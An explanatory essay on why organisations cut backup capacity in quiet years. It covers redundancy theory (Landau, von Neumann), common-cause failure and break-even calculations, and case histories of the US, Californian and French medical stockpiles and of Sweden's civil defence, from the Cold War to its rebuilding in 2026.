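# Why spare and backup capacity is cut in calm times, and whether human backup for government AI would be cut too

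## What is standby capacity, and how is its worth calculated?

Standby capacity is the staff, stock or equipment that an organisation keeps for emergencies and does not need on an ordinary day. Governments, hospitals, electricity companies and manufacturers all hold some, and they have often cut it after a long run of quiet years. As governments hand office work to artificial intelligence (AI), it is unclear whether they will keep paying staff who could take the work back if the system failed.

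A spare tyre in a car is an everyday example of standby capacity. In ordinary speech, people confuse standby capacity with some related ideas. *Redundancy* means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job still gets done when one way fails, as in a building with both stairs and a lift. *Spare capacity* is the part of a working system that stays unused on an ordinary day, such as the empty seats on a mid-morning bus. A *strategic stockpile* is a supply of goods that a government holds, or makes others hold, for use in a crisis. A family that keeps bottled water and tinned food for a power cut does the same on a small scale.

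Backup units can run continuously or stand idle until needed. An airliner runs all its engines throughout the flight, though it could stay up on fewer, while a hospital's emergency generator starts only when the mains fail. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge aircraft, counts both as redundancy. Extra units are spare only if the owner can do without them. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), an article on military planning, reserves the term "true redundancy" for identical units of which only one needs to succeed, such as parallel radio links carrying the same message. The United States increased its armoured divisions from five to 16 during the Second World War, but it had fighting for all of them to do, so the new divisions added output rather than backup. Likewise, a hospital that opens a second ward and fills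 it gains no spare beds.

### Landau's defence of duplication

By the 1960s, the habit of treating duplicates as waste was backed by a theory that each task should ideally belong to one office, without overlap. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, applied this theory to weapons through his Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. According to *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, officials were to lay out every project, find the duplicates and keep the single best.

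The political scientist Martin Landau attacked that ideal in a 1969 article called "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The airliner's rudder had failed in some way, and the pilot told him afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made it possible to compensate. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and he attributed both its reliability and its adaptability to that redundancy.

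His main objection to the streamlined organisation was that nobody could detect an error in it if it had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", as he wrote in a passage that opens Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*. If one office produces the only estimate, there is nothing to check it against. A second office, working separately, will sometimes disagree, which shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. With a third, two that agree can outvote the other. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed this in 1956 as a way to build dependable computers from undependable vacuum tubes, by feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. If each machine errs 1 time in 100 and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three errs about 3 times in 10,000.

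Landau applied the same point to policy. A plan becomes an experiment when an agency carries it out, and an experiment without a control cannot show whether another plan would have done better. He therefore wanted agencies to run several rival strategies at once, and separately. He thought managers who saved money by settling on one plan too early were making a false economy. American satellite launches illustrate this. According to Acquisition Talk, the Department of Defense was paying over $400 million a launch on average, and nobody could have known how excessive that was until SpaceX, a rival launch company, built a rocket that could do the job for under $100 million.

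Doran's 2011 law-review article, *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, still described the older doctrine, that redundancy should be cut as far as possible, as the dominant academic view. Congress had by then ordered its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to look for duplicate programmes every year, and the first report listed 82 programmes on teacher quality and 47 on employment and job training. Doran traced overlaps like these to congressional committees, each of which has reason to protect its own programmes, and supposed that legislators seldom choose redundancy for its own sake. Landau's defence does not cover all of these overlaps, because overlapping programmes expose errors only if somebody compares their results, and serve as backups only if one can take on the other's work.

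The efficiency school also sometimes accepted backups. A reader of Acquisition Talk's 2022 post objected that McNamara had also supported the nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any one of which could have devastated the Soviet Union. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) examined Landau's argument through case studies of American public transport agencies. The question was still open in 2003, when Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* asked whether redundant agencies are wasteful duplication or a hedge against political uncertainty.

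### The multiplication rule and its weak point

Two units are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. Two independent pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000, and three fail together 1 time in a million. Landau drew attention to how quickly redundancy reduces risk, since each added unit multiplies the risk by its own small chance of failure. Without redundancy, the chances of success multiply too, so a process of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time is completed only 36.6% of the time. Giving every step an independent backup raises that to 99%.

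Regulators rely heavily on the rule. According to Downer, the US aviation authority wants any safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing one unit for that long would take 114,000 years. Manufacturers can instead test much less reliable parts for a practicable time and multiply the parts' failure probabilities to get a figure they could not have measured directly.

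Real units, however, are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power cut that stops both pumps. The chance of losing both is now 0.001 for the power cut plus 0.999 × 0.0001 for the pumps failing independently, or about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the earlier figure. Engineers call it *common-cause failure* when one event disables the main system and its backup together.

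| Pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 in 10,000 | about 110 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 11 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 in 10,000 | about 10 in 10,000 |

The power cut accounts for 9% of the risk to a single pump but 91% of the risk to the pair, so a third pump hardly helps. Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, a chapter of a reliability textbook, call it "an illusion" that adding enough units will reach any target. They instead multiply the first unit's chance of failure by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. For the pumps, that conditional chance is about 10%, compared with the 1% that the simple rule assumes.

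A single cause can disable a system and its backups together. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. They restarted below the cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a warning of one as an instrument fault. Identical design can also make backups fail together. On the maiden flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because neither could handle the same large number. Shared maintenance can have the same effect. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same staff had checked all three engines and left the oil seals off each of them.

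Engineers try to restore independence through *design diversity*, which means using backups that do the same job by different means. In the experiments that Downer reviews, it made systems safer than identical copies did, but less safe than full independence would have. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on fault detection in industrial machinery, cites experiments in which independently written programs failed on the same hard inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the paper's own field data, two detection methods agreed on 386 alarms, but only 21% of these were correct, compared with 40% for the better method alone. The same bursts of noise and corrupted recordings had caused false alarms in both methods.

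Standby units can also break without anyone noticing. US regulators complained in 1995 that the reserve part in the Boeing 737's rudder control did so little work that it could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster. The risk of a hidden fault grows the longer a unit goes untested. Suppose an emergency generator has a 1% chance each month of developing such a fault. Its chance of starting is 99% after a month without a test, but about 30% after ten years.

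### When a reserve pays

A backup may work perfectly and still cost more than it saves. Under the usual break-even rule, a reserve is worth keeping if the yearly chance of the crisis, multiplied by the loss the reserve would prevent, exceeds its yearly cost. For example, a hypothetical reserve might cost $10 million a year and prevent a $1 billion loss in a crisis that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year, which is twice its cost. It would break even if the yearly chance were 1%.

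The rule assumes that the reserve will work. If it has only a 40% chance of working when needed, the expected benefit falls to $8 million, which is less than the reserve costs. Spending too little on tests and upkeep can therefore turn a worthwhile reserve into one that is not worth keeping.

The rule also helps decide how many backups to buy, and of what kind. If the pumps' chances of failure are yearly and losing all pumping costs $1 billion, the second electric pump is worth about $9.9 million a year. A third is worth about $99,000, since it would also stop in a power cut. A third pump that runs on diesel, and fails as often as the others but for unrelated reasons, is worth about $1.1 million. People have sometimes served as this different kind of backup. A NASA engineer whom Downer quotes called the Apollo astronaut "a redundant component" who could take over from automatic control at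 his own discretion. People can improvise when a machine fails in a way its designers never imagined, but Downer adds that they are poor at watching for very rare failures and get little practice at dealing with them.

Even a reserve that is well worth its cost will go unused for most of its life. The invented reserve has a 98% chance of getting through any given year without a crisis, so the chance of 20 such years in a row is 0.98^20, or about 67%. In about two cases out of three, then, the people responsible will have nothing to show for the $200 million spent over those two decades. The cost appears in the budget every year, but any benefit is a disaster that did not happen, which budget offices and voters find hard to credit.

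The quiet years are also weak evidence that the money was wasted. A wasteful reserve might have the same cost and the same $1 billion at stake but a crisis chance of only 0.5% a year, so that it returns $5 million on average for every $10 million spent. It would have about a 90% chance of going 20 years without use. An official who at first thought the reserve equally likely to be worthwhile or wasteful in this way should, after 20 quiet years, put the chance that it is wasteful at only about 58%.

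Governments usually measure efficiency in a way that leaves little room for this reasoning. Thomas Elston of Oxford, interviewed in the Blavatnik School of Government's *How governments get efficiency wrong*, defines efficiency as the ratio of inputs to outputs, and a reserve that goes unused for a year adds to the inputs but not the outputs. *President Trump promises to make government efficient* (Selin, 2025) recounts more than a century of efficiency drives by American presidents. Industry got its own version in 1988, when the researcher John Krafcik coined the term "lean production" for factories modelled on Toyota's. Stocks there were "kept at an absolute minimum", in the words quoted by Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013), so that defects came to light at once. Krafcik and Landau both wanted errors to surface early but gave opposite advice. Both had some reason, since a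 large stock of spare parts can hide a bad batch for weeks and a second supplier can expose one. Krafcik first considered calling the method "fragile", according to Cusumano, Holweg and colleagues (2021) in *Commentaries on "The Lenses of Lean"*. The term "lean" has since spread to hospitals and supply chains, and Cusumano, who helped supervise Krafcik's thesis, warns that holding no buffer stock in a volatile environment can be disastrous.

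## What happened to medical stockpiles between pandemics?

Masks, drugs and vaccines expire, so a medical stockpile shrinks unless somebody keeps paying to replace them. The supply of masks in the US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's reserve of medicines and medical equipment, shrank this way during the 2010s. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the reserve began in 1999 as a defence against biological and chemical attack. Congress widened its purpose to all public health emergencies after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Officials have since used it for hurricanes, Ebola, Zika and two pandemics.

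### How the masks ran down

The H5N1 strain of bird flu emerged in Asia in 2003, and fears that it would mutate and spread between people prompted the government to prepare for a pandemic. Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) about $5.6 billion for this in fiscal 2006, according to GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011). The department spent about $3.1 billion on vaccines and $1.3 billion on antiviral drugs, leaving about $1.2 billion for everything else. The government also bought N95 respirators for the stockpile. These masks seal against the face and filter out about 95% of airborne particles. The government's target was 100 million, the head of the manufacturers' trade association said in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year*.

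The country needed them three years later, when a laboratory detected the first American case of H1N1 swine flu on 15 April 2009. Eleven days later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then ran the stockpile, released a quarter of its flu supplies, and by 3 May every state had its share. More shipments followed that year. In all, the stockpile sent out 85 million N95s, the largest deployment in its history, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. CBS News's figures add up to 98.5 million, but that is probably too high, because they count 39 million N95s in the first release, and GAO's 39 million also includes face masks, gowns and gloves.

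Mask makers and public health officials both told the government to refill the stock. The manufacturers' association urged "immediate action" in mid-2009 and warned of shortages in the next pandemic. The association of state health officials repeated the advice in 2010, in a federally funded report. Of the two groups, only the manufacturers stood to profit. HHS did buy some protective equipment in response to H1N1, and most of what it held ten years later came from those purchases.

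Most of the masks that had gone from the US stockpile were not replaced before COVID-19. In December 2019 it held 12.6 million usable N95s, and in early 2020 HHS disclosed that another 5 million had expired. Together with 30 million surgical masks, the usable stock was about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. The official in charge of preparedness mistakenly told a Senate committee that he had 35 million N95s, almost three times the real number.

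The Strategic National Stockpile shipped 90% of its pandemic supplies to the states between 11 and 24 March 2020, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March. Large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April, Biesecker (2020) reported from contract records in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*. Meanwhile, hospitals bought protective equipment from paint stores, car-repair suppliers and beauty salons.

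### Why anthrax came before masks

The government kept buying supplies for the stockpile throughout the 2010s, but it seldom bought masks. GAO counted about $4.8 billion of purchases from fiscal 2015 to 2021, excluding emergency COVID-19 money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that was spent on vaccines and drugs for anthrax and smallpox. From 2015 to 2019, HHS spent about $33 million on ventilators and made no purchase of protective equipment larger than $1 million.

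Anthrax and smallpox products are expensive to stockpile because they expire and have few buyers besides the government. One anthrax vaccine lasts four years and one smallpox pill seven, so the government has to replace its whole stock at those intervals to maintain it. A single manufacturer made four of the main products and relied on the US government as its principal customer. In 2016 an official review gave those four priority to keep their production lines open, and between 2015 and 2021 the government spent $1.7 billion on them. Mask makers could survive without federal orders because hospitals and factories also buy masks.

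Successful research also raised the stockpile's costs. Another HHS office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays companies to develop treatments for such threats and often buys the first batch. The stockpile must then store each new product and pay to replace it. Officials estimated that the stockpile needed $1.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to maintain its existing stock and take on new products from BARDA, but Congress gave it $845 million.

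In most years from 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested. Officials limited funding earlier, when they drafted the request. Until 2018 the stockpile was part of the CDC, and its managers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they could not ask for more without taking money from other CDC programmes. A reserve of unused masks therefore had to compete for money with programmes for diseases that already had patients. The auditors found that the stockpile's budget had stayed roughly flat since 2002, and had drifted down between 2010 and 2017, while its duties kept growing.

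The shortfall extended well beyond masks. In July 2021 the stockpile still held less than the quantities recommended in 2016 for most types of product, according to GAO. HHS keeps the exact figures secret. One official told the auditors that meeting every target would cost billions of dollars more each year, and the agency had never calculated the full sum. A panel of experts from several agencies was supposed to recommend every year how much of each product to hold. It did not meet from 2018 to 2020, during a reorganisation, so officials used its 2016 review to plan purchases for fiscal 2020 to 2022. Newer reviews might not have restored the mask supply, though, because the panel had advised against buying masks.

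### Could the market have supplied the masks?

There was a sensible reason for that advice. Hardly anyone except a government will store smallpox vaccine, whereas hospitals bought masks every week from ordinary suppliers. The stockpile's managers could not afford everything, so they spent the money on goods that they could not buy quickly in an emergency. Greg Burel, a former director of the stockpile, explained this to a Senate committee in June 2020. An official from the Obama administration similarly told CBS News that after 2009 the government paid for research into better masks instead of restocking the existing kind, which it expected to buy on the open market in a crisis. Nicole Lurie, who led HHS's preparedness office from 2009 to 2017, said the government had procedures for checking the whole country's inventory and speeding up supply at the first sign of need. These procedures had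 worked during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015.

Relying on the market for masks works when an emergency is local or the patients are few, because suppliers elsewhere still have masks to sell. In a pandemic, every country wants masks at once. American hospitals relied on just-in-time delivery, keeping little stock and reordering constantly. Manufacturers also kept minimal stocks, and the states had no stockpiles of their own. All of them turned to the same, largely foreign, factories in the same weeks. The market was supposed to back up the stockpile, but the pandemic emptied both, which makes this a common-cause failure.

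The government had evidence of this weakness before COVID-19. In August 2019 HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise that simulated a flu pandemic. It showed that the world's factories could not meet American demand and that other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. HHS issued its report in January 2020, too late for anyone to act on it.

Lurie defends the plan by saying that it depended on starting early, and that officials should have begun assessing and buying in late December 2019 or early January 2020 but did not. An order in January would probably have secured some masks, since supplies from China began to fall only in February. It is harder to believe that it would have secured enough, given what the exercise had shown two seasons before.

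Refilling the stock would have taken a small part of the budget. If an N95 costs a dollar and lasts five years, replacing 85 million of them twice in the 2010s would have cost $170 million, plus storage. The stockpile received about $600 million a year, so the masks would have taken about 3% of its funding for the decade. They would still have run out. A stock of 100 million is a third of the 300 million masks that the health secretary, Alex Azar, gave in February 2020 as the minimum need, and about 3% of the 3.5 billion estimated for a severe pandemic. But it could have protected hospital staff in the first weeks, while factories expanded.

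### California and France

California built its own reserve in 2006, also out of fear of bird flu. The *Los Angeles Times* and the investigative newsroom Reveal reported its history in March 2020. Under Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, the state spent hundreds of millions of dollars on emergency equipment, including three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, 2,400 portable ventilators, 50 million N95s and kits for another 21,000 beds. In 2011 his successor, Jerry Brown, faced a $26 billion deficit and stopped paying to store and maintain the equipment. The state gave ventilators to hospitals and local health agencies without any money for upkeep, and it let the masks expire.

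The cut saved at most $5.8 million a year, or about 0.02% of the deficit. The state had already spent the purchase price, so the only fair comparison was between the upkeep and the benefit. Under the break-even rule, $5.8 million a year is worth paying for a 1% yearly chance of preventing $580 million of losses. A pandemic or a large earthquake could easily cost California that much. Replacing 50 million masks whenever they expired would have cost more, but the state could have given up the masks and kept the hospitals and ventilators.

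France ran down a far larger stock. Health minister Olivier Véran told parliament in March 2020 that the state had held about 1 billion surgical masks and 600 million FFP2 masks, the European counterpart of the N95, in 2010. Ten years later it had about 150 million surgical masks, including children's sizes, and no FFP2 masks. According to Véran, officials had concluded in 2011 and 2013 that France no longer needed huge stocks because factories, notably in Asia, could supply masks when needed. New guidance in 2013 also left employers, including hospitals, to stock their own FFP2 masks.

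France lost much of its mask stockpile late. A Senate inquiry found that the state still had about 750 million masks at the end of 2017. Tests in 2018 showed that most of them were unfit for use, and officials ordered only about 100 million to replace them. France therefore relied on foreign factories for masks in an emergency, as the United States did, and that supply failed both countries in the same month.

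### Where the stocks stand in 2026

The United States rebuilt its stockpile in about two years with emergency money. HHS committed $6.1 billion to COVID-19 supplies for the stockpile in fiscal 2020 and 2021, mostly for protective equipment and ventilators. The goals in the table are the quantities officials thought would last 90 days in a pandemic, and the counts come from GAO.

| Item | December 2019 | Early 2022 | 90-day goal |
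|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |
| Nasal swabs for tests | none | 0.74 million | 54 million |

Some of this stock was already shrinking. The White House began distributing 400 million N95s to the public in January 2022, and the number of stockpiled nasal swabs had fallen from 18 million in October 2020. HHS also dropped the previous administration's plan to store the raw ingredients of 25 drugs.

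HHS expected to pay about $111 million a year to store, repair and deploy the new ventilators, or 13% of the stockpile's regular budget for 2022. One official said only two people in the relevant branch were experts in protective equipment. Hospitals could have used masks nearing their expiry dates, but the stockpile had no legal power to sell them and use the proceeds to buy new ones. If an N95 lasts about five years, those bought in the rush of 2020 and 2021 expired in 2025 and 2026, unless testing extended their shelf life. Keeping the stock at its 2022 level would then require a second round of purchases from ordinary budgets.

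States also enlarged their own stocks during the pandemic. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) drew on a survey of all 62 state, local and territorial health departments that receive federal preparedness money. Officials reported needing federal help to manage their expanded stockpiles. The main federal guidance on using the national stockpile dated from 2014, four years before HHS moved the stockpile from the CDC to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

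The federal government now wants those state stocks to do part of the job its own reserve did in 2009. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (September 2026), by a long-serving stockpile official, describes how the work is divided. The national stockpile concentrates on specialised products, such as antitoxins, that are hard or impossible to buy elsewhere. State, local and tribal stockpiles are to be the first source of commercially available products, and the national stockpile is to help when they run out. ASPR offers them advice, training and some supplies, but they get no dedicated federal funding to set up or maintain their stocks.

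State stockpiling is safer than relying on the market, because a mask in a state warehouse does not depend on a foreign factory. Local stocks can also reach hospitals sooner. But the plan relies on governments that mostly held nothing before 2020 to maintain the stocks, and it repeats the old reasoning that federal money should go to goods nobody else will store. California had the kind of reserve that ASPR now recommends, and gave it up to save $5.8 million a year. ASPR names North Dakota as a state with a strong stockpile today. Whether most other states keep theirs will depend on what their legislatures do in the next bad budget years.

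Canada shows how a government can keep a stockpile and still neglect it. Auditor General Karen Hogan reported on the country's stockpile in October 2026, in *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026). The Public Health Agency had not managed its emergency stocks effectively, according to *Poor oversight and vague outlines*, a summary by the parliamentary journalist Smith (2026). The summary links to a newspaper report of a reserve overflowing with expired protective equipment. The opposition Conservatives accused the Liberal government of failing to learn from COVID-19. The government accepted the audit's recommendations and pointed to recent progress, according to *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (NetNewsLedger, 2026).

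Three weeks later, Duggan and Morrison (2026) reported another loss in *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction*. Federal accounts showed that a freezer breakdown had ruined $2 million of a drug that the agency kept for a biological threat. A year earlier, the agency had written off $20 million of drugs after a different freezer malfunction.

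## What happened to civil defence after the Cold War?

During the Cold War, Sweden prepared its whole society for war. After 1990 it sold, gave away or destroyed most of what it had prepared, and since 2015 it has been trying to rebuild it.

Under what Swedes call *total defence*, the government planned the armed forces, state agencies, private firms and households as a single system, so that people would still have food, heat and medical care while the army fought. Civil defence is the non-military part. Sweden belonged to no alliance and meant to stay neutral in any war, so it had to assume it might be cut off from its suppliers. The Swedish Defence Commission (2026), a cross-party body that advises the government, still expects every resident to contribute to total defence.

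### What Sweden held

In the early 1980s, Swedish officials planned for a war on their own soil, a blockade while Sweden stayed neutral, and a peacetime trade crisis like the oil shocks of the 1970s. *Beredskap är det nya gröna* (Asplund, Eriksson and Mårald, 2025), a collection of essays on the history of Swedish food and forestry preparedness, describes the planning for food. Sweden grew most of what it ate, but its farms depended on imported diesel, fertiliser and protein feed. The official goal was to get through three years of war with imports at about a fifth of their normal level. Before the 1982 defence decision, the agency in charge reported that the country could not yet do this.

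The planners intended to change what farmers produced. According to one official study, in a long blockade pig farming would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its normal size and poultry farming would nearly stop, while the land under potatoes and pulses would grow to two and a half times its usual area. The study allowed three years for the change. Stocks of fertiliser, feed and food were meant to supply the country during those years, and fertiliser was the most expensive to store.

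*Rapport om lagringsförmåga och lagringsstruktur i den svenska livsmedelskedjan* (Asplund and Furu, 2023), a study for two farm organisations, reports that the Swedish state kept about twenty kinds of food and farm supplies in rock caverns and warehouses. Most were plant products that keep for years, and the stocks were meant to last roughly six months. In 1986–87 the government valued them at about SEK 900 million, or SEK 2.2 billion in 2023 money. The state also held oil, medicines and about fifty field hospitals. Sweden still has some 67,000 shelters with room for seven million people, but it has built none since 2002, according to the Wilson Center's *In from the Cold*.

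Much of the system consisted of people and lists. Ingrid Petersson, who led a state inquiry into food supply, remembers the papers her grandfather kept as a wartime farm coordinator in southern Sweden. They listed the workers, horses, tractors and milk cows on every farm in his district. The state kept similar records on "war-important companies". Officials were supposed to visit each company at least every three years and record what it would produce in wartime and what staff, power, machines and raw materials it would need.

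These records were often worthless. In *K-företagen och det ekonomiska försvaret under perioden 1962–2002*, Eriksson, Ottosson and Jansson (2025) easily found archived forms from the mid-1960s that nobody seems to have touched until a note in the 1990s declared them void. Many companies had no current agreement with the state, and the system would have needed a long warning before a war to work as intended. The defence decision of 1977 had also steered money to struggling textile firms, more to save jobs than to clothe the country in a blockade. Some of the backup capacity Sweden later abolished therefore existed only on paper.

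### How Sweden wound it down

The cuts began before the Berlin Wall fell. In 1987 parliament cut the textile subsidies sharply, despite public protests from Gunnar Nordbeck, who ran the agency for economic defence. The government also stopped planning for years of isolation. It now expected any war to follow a crisis of up to a year, during which some trade would continue, so it reduced the stocks of farm supplies. It still wanted more food stored in the far north, which grows little of its own, and as late as 1992 it wanted to be able to start rationing within four weeks of a decision.

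Harald Svensson, a former chief economist of the Swedish Board of Agriculture, describes the next steps in the collection edited by Asplund and colleagues. On 22 December 1994, ten days before Sweden joined the European Union, the government halted all new purchases of farm supplies for the stocks. By 1996 it had concluded that no state could launch a large-scale attack in Europe without lengthy preparations, and that Sweden could close its food stocks altogether. The country was to have up to a year to rebuild its defences if the outlook worsened.

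In its plans for 1998 to 2000, the Board of Agriculture rated the food supply in an armed attack as acceptable in southern and central Sweden but barely acceptable in the north, where it doubted that anyone could build up stocks within a year. The sales went ahead, and most of the farm supplies had gone by the end of 1997 and the last of the food by 2001. The government's list of eleven fields that needed especially good preparation for emergencies included water but not food.

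In a series of defence bills between 1999 and 2004, the Swedish government judged an armed attack unlikely for the next ten years, as Hägglund (2020) recounts in *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness*. The state sold, donated or destroyed its remaining emergency stocks, including medicine and oil. It kept two of its field hospitals and burned 7.3 million protective masks (probably gas masks, the usual meaning of the Swedish word). Parliament closed down the economic defence system, including its register of companies, in 2002, and civilian conscription ended in 2008.

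The armed forces were clearing out their own stores at the same time, since more than half of their supplies had become surplus. The Swedish parliament's auditors found that the forces did this hastily, with arbitrary judgements and unreliable calculations. The auditors did not examine the civil stocks, which seem to have been cleared in a more orderly way. The government had told officials to sell the farm supplies slowly enough to avoid needless losses.

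The food sales brought in about SEK 1.1 billion. According to Asplund and Furu, the government expected to save another SEK 200 million a year, or about SEK 23 per resident, by no longer keeping the stocks.

### Why the cuts looked sensible

The Soviet Union had collapsed, and both sides had cut their forces heavily. Sweden was in a deep financial crisis, with a budget deficit of more than a tenth of its national income in 1993. It was hard to justify spending on fertiliser stocks for a war that nobody expected when hospitals and pensions also needed money. Petersson worked at the finance ministry when it was selling oil from the reserves, and later handled medical preparedness at the health ministry. She recalls that no party took much interest in the subject, and that the medical stores held ageing equipment that hospitals would have struggled to use. In her view, scrapping the stocks seems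 foolish now, but keeping them seemed equally foolish at the time.

The government also argued that joining the European Union would make imports safer in a crisis, since about three quarters of Sweden's foreign trade was already with western Europe. But membership made the old methods harder to use. In 1992 the Board of Agriculture found that Swedish preparedness and the European market rested on opposite principles. Sweden wanted to be able to feed itself, while the Community wanted each region to produce what it did best and trade for the rest. The state could still keep food stocks under European law, but it might be unable to stop traders from exporting the food after its release. Rationing and price controls would probably be possible only after cooperation between the member states had begun to break down.

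The forecasters of the 1990s did well on the main point, the threat. No one has attacked Sweden, and Svensson notes that the country had no food shortage in the quarter-century after it gave up its stocks. Their confidence in European trade was less justified. In the spring of 2020, France and Germany stopped exporting certain medical goods that they needed against COVID-19, and Sweden had not prepared for other member states doing so. According to Hägglund, nobody was in charge of the national supply of medical equipment, because each of the 21 regions had its own arrangements. Finland, which had kept its stocks, held three to twelve months' supply of some 1,400 medicines.

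### Rebuilding from 2015

In 2013 Sweden's Supreme Commander estimated that the country could hold out against an attack for about a week. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the following year Sweden resumed planning for total defence. In 2018 the government sent every household a brochure on what to do in a crisis or war, the first in 57 years. Sweden was slower to rebuild its stocks. In March 2020 Livsmedelsverket (2020), the Swedish food agency, reported that the country held no emergency reserves of food or farm supplies. Sweden did not fund civil defence substantially until after 2020, according to the Swedish Defence Commission.

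Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that. The government's plan for 2025 to 2030 gives civil defence more than SEK 37.5 billion and the armed forces more than SEK 170 billion, according to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030*. In September 2025 the government proposed about SEK 12 billion more for 2026 to 2028, which would raise annual civil defence funding from SEK 2.7 billion in 2022 to SEK 19.4 billion in 2028, according to the ministry's *New package for stronger civil defence*. The aim is for society to keep working through at least three months of war in Europe, down from a target of three years in the 1980s.

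Sweden's first new grain reserves are going to the four northernmost counties, which depend entirely on grain from the south. The counties include the region whose supplies the Board of Agriculture had called barely acceptable in the 1990s. The Board was to open bidding for storage contracts on 15 October 2025, and the government set aside SEK 575 million in its 2026 budget, according to AFP's *Sweden to establish emergency grain stocks in north* (2025). That sum equals the budget package's total for food and drinking water that year, of which SEK 500 million was for emergency stocks. The Board calculated that 90 to 95% of the population could live on grain for three months without nutritional deficiencies.

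The new reserves will work differently from the old caverns. The Board of Agriculture (Jordbruksverket) proposed *rotating stocks*, in which a grain company may sell the state's grain as long as it replaces it with the same quantity of similar quality. This keeps the grain from spoiling in storage, and it is cheap where companies already have silos. The far north needs the reserves most, but it has few farmers and no merchant-owned grain stores, so the method cannot work fully there.

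The government also wants a legal duty to hold such stocks. Regeringen's *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan* (2026), a draft law that the Swedish government sent for legal review in February 2026, would require emergency stocks in Sweden. The state would own the goods, so creditors could not seize them if a storage company went bankrupt. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. It leaves the quantities to the government, so a future cabinet could comply and still keep very little. It also lets the government decide who receives the goods when it opens a store. This partly addresses the old worry about exports, though Svensson still asks what use a reserve would be if the food could leave the country through an open European market.

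Sweden's first national strategy for supply in a crisis came in 2026. Its goals are to keep goods flowing, make up for market failures and decide who comes first in a shortage, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector. Its 19 priority measures include better stockpiling, continuity plans and cooperation with the other Nordic countries. The strategy is guidance for agencies, municipalities and firms, and most of the work of turning it into contracts and warehouses remains to be done. The inquiry that drafted it, published in the official report series SOU, found that work on supply preparedness had been largely dormant for the first two decades of the century.

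In June 2026 the Swedish Defence Commission reported that Sweden still mostly lacked the reserves and tailored agreements with companies it would need to withstand a war. Work on securing supplies had begun in only a few fields, such as health care and food, and was at an early stage. Officials had not settled the legal and practical questions about rationing, which their predecessors had expected to introduce within four weeks. Many private firms had no arrangement for financing the extra resilience the state wanted from them.

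The Commission also described the parties' 2025 agreement to let the state borrow up to SEK 300 billion for defence, including up to SEK 50 billion for civilian infrastructure and for stocks of food, medicine and fuel. The government has since earmarked about SEK 30 billion for transport infrastructure, which leaves at most SEK 20 billion for the stocks and other civilian infrastructure. Roads and railways matter in a war, but people also use them every day, which makes spending on them easier to justify than spending on stockpiles.

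### How the time and the cost compare

| What Sweden gave up | When | First step back |
|---|---|---|
| State stocks of food and farm supplies | 1994–2001 | Bidding for grain storage, October 2025 |
| Register of war-important companies | 1987–2002 | Inquiry proposed new supply contracts, 2025 |
| Building new shelters | 2002 | Money to renovate old ones, 2023 |
| Civilian conscription | 2008 | Partly restored, January 2024 |

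Svensson estimates that dismantling the food reserves took just over five years. Planners in the 1990s had allowed one year for rebuilding, but ten years passed between the decision to resume planning and the first bidding for grain storage, and the northern reserve is only the beginning.

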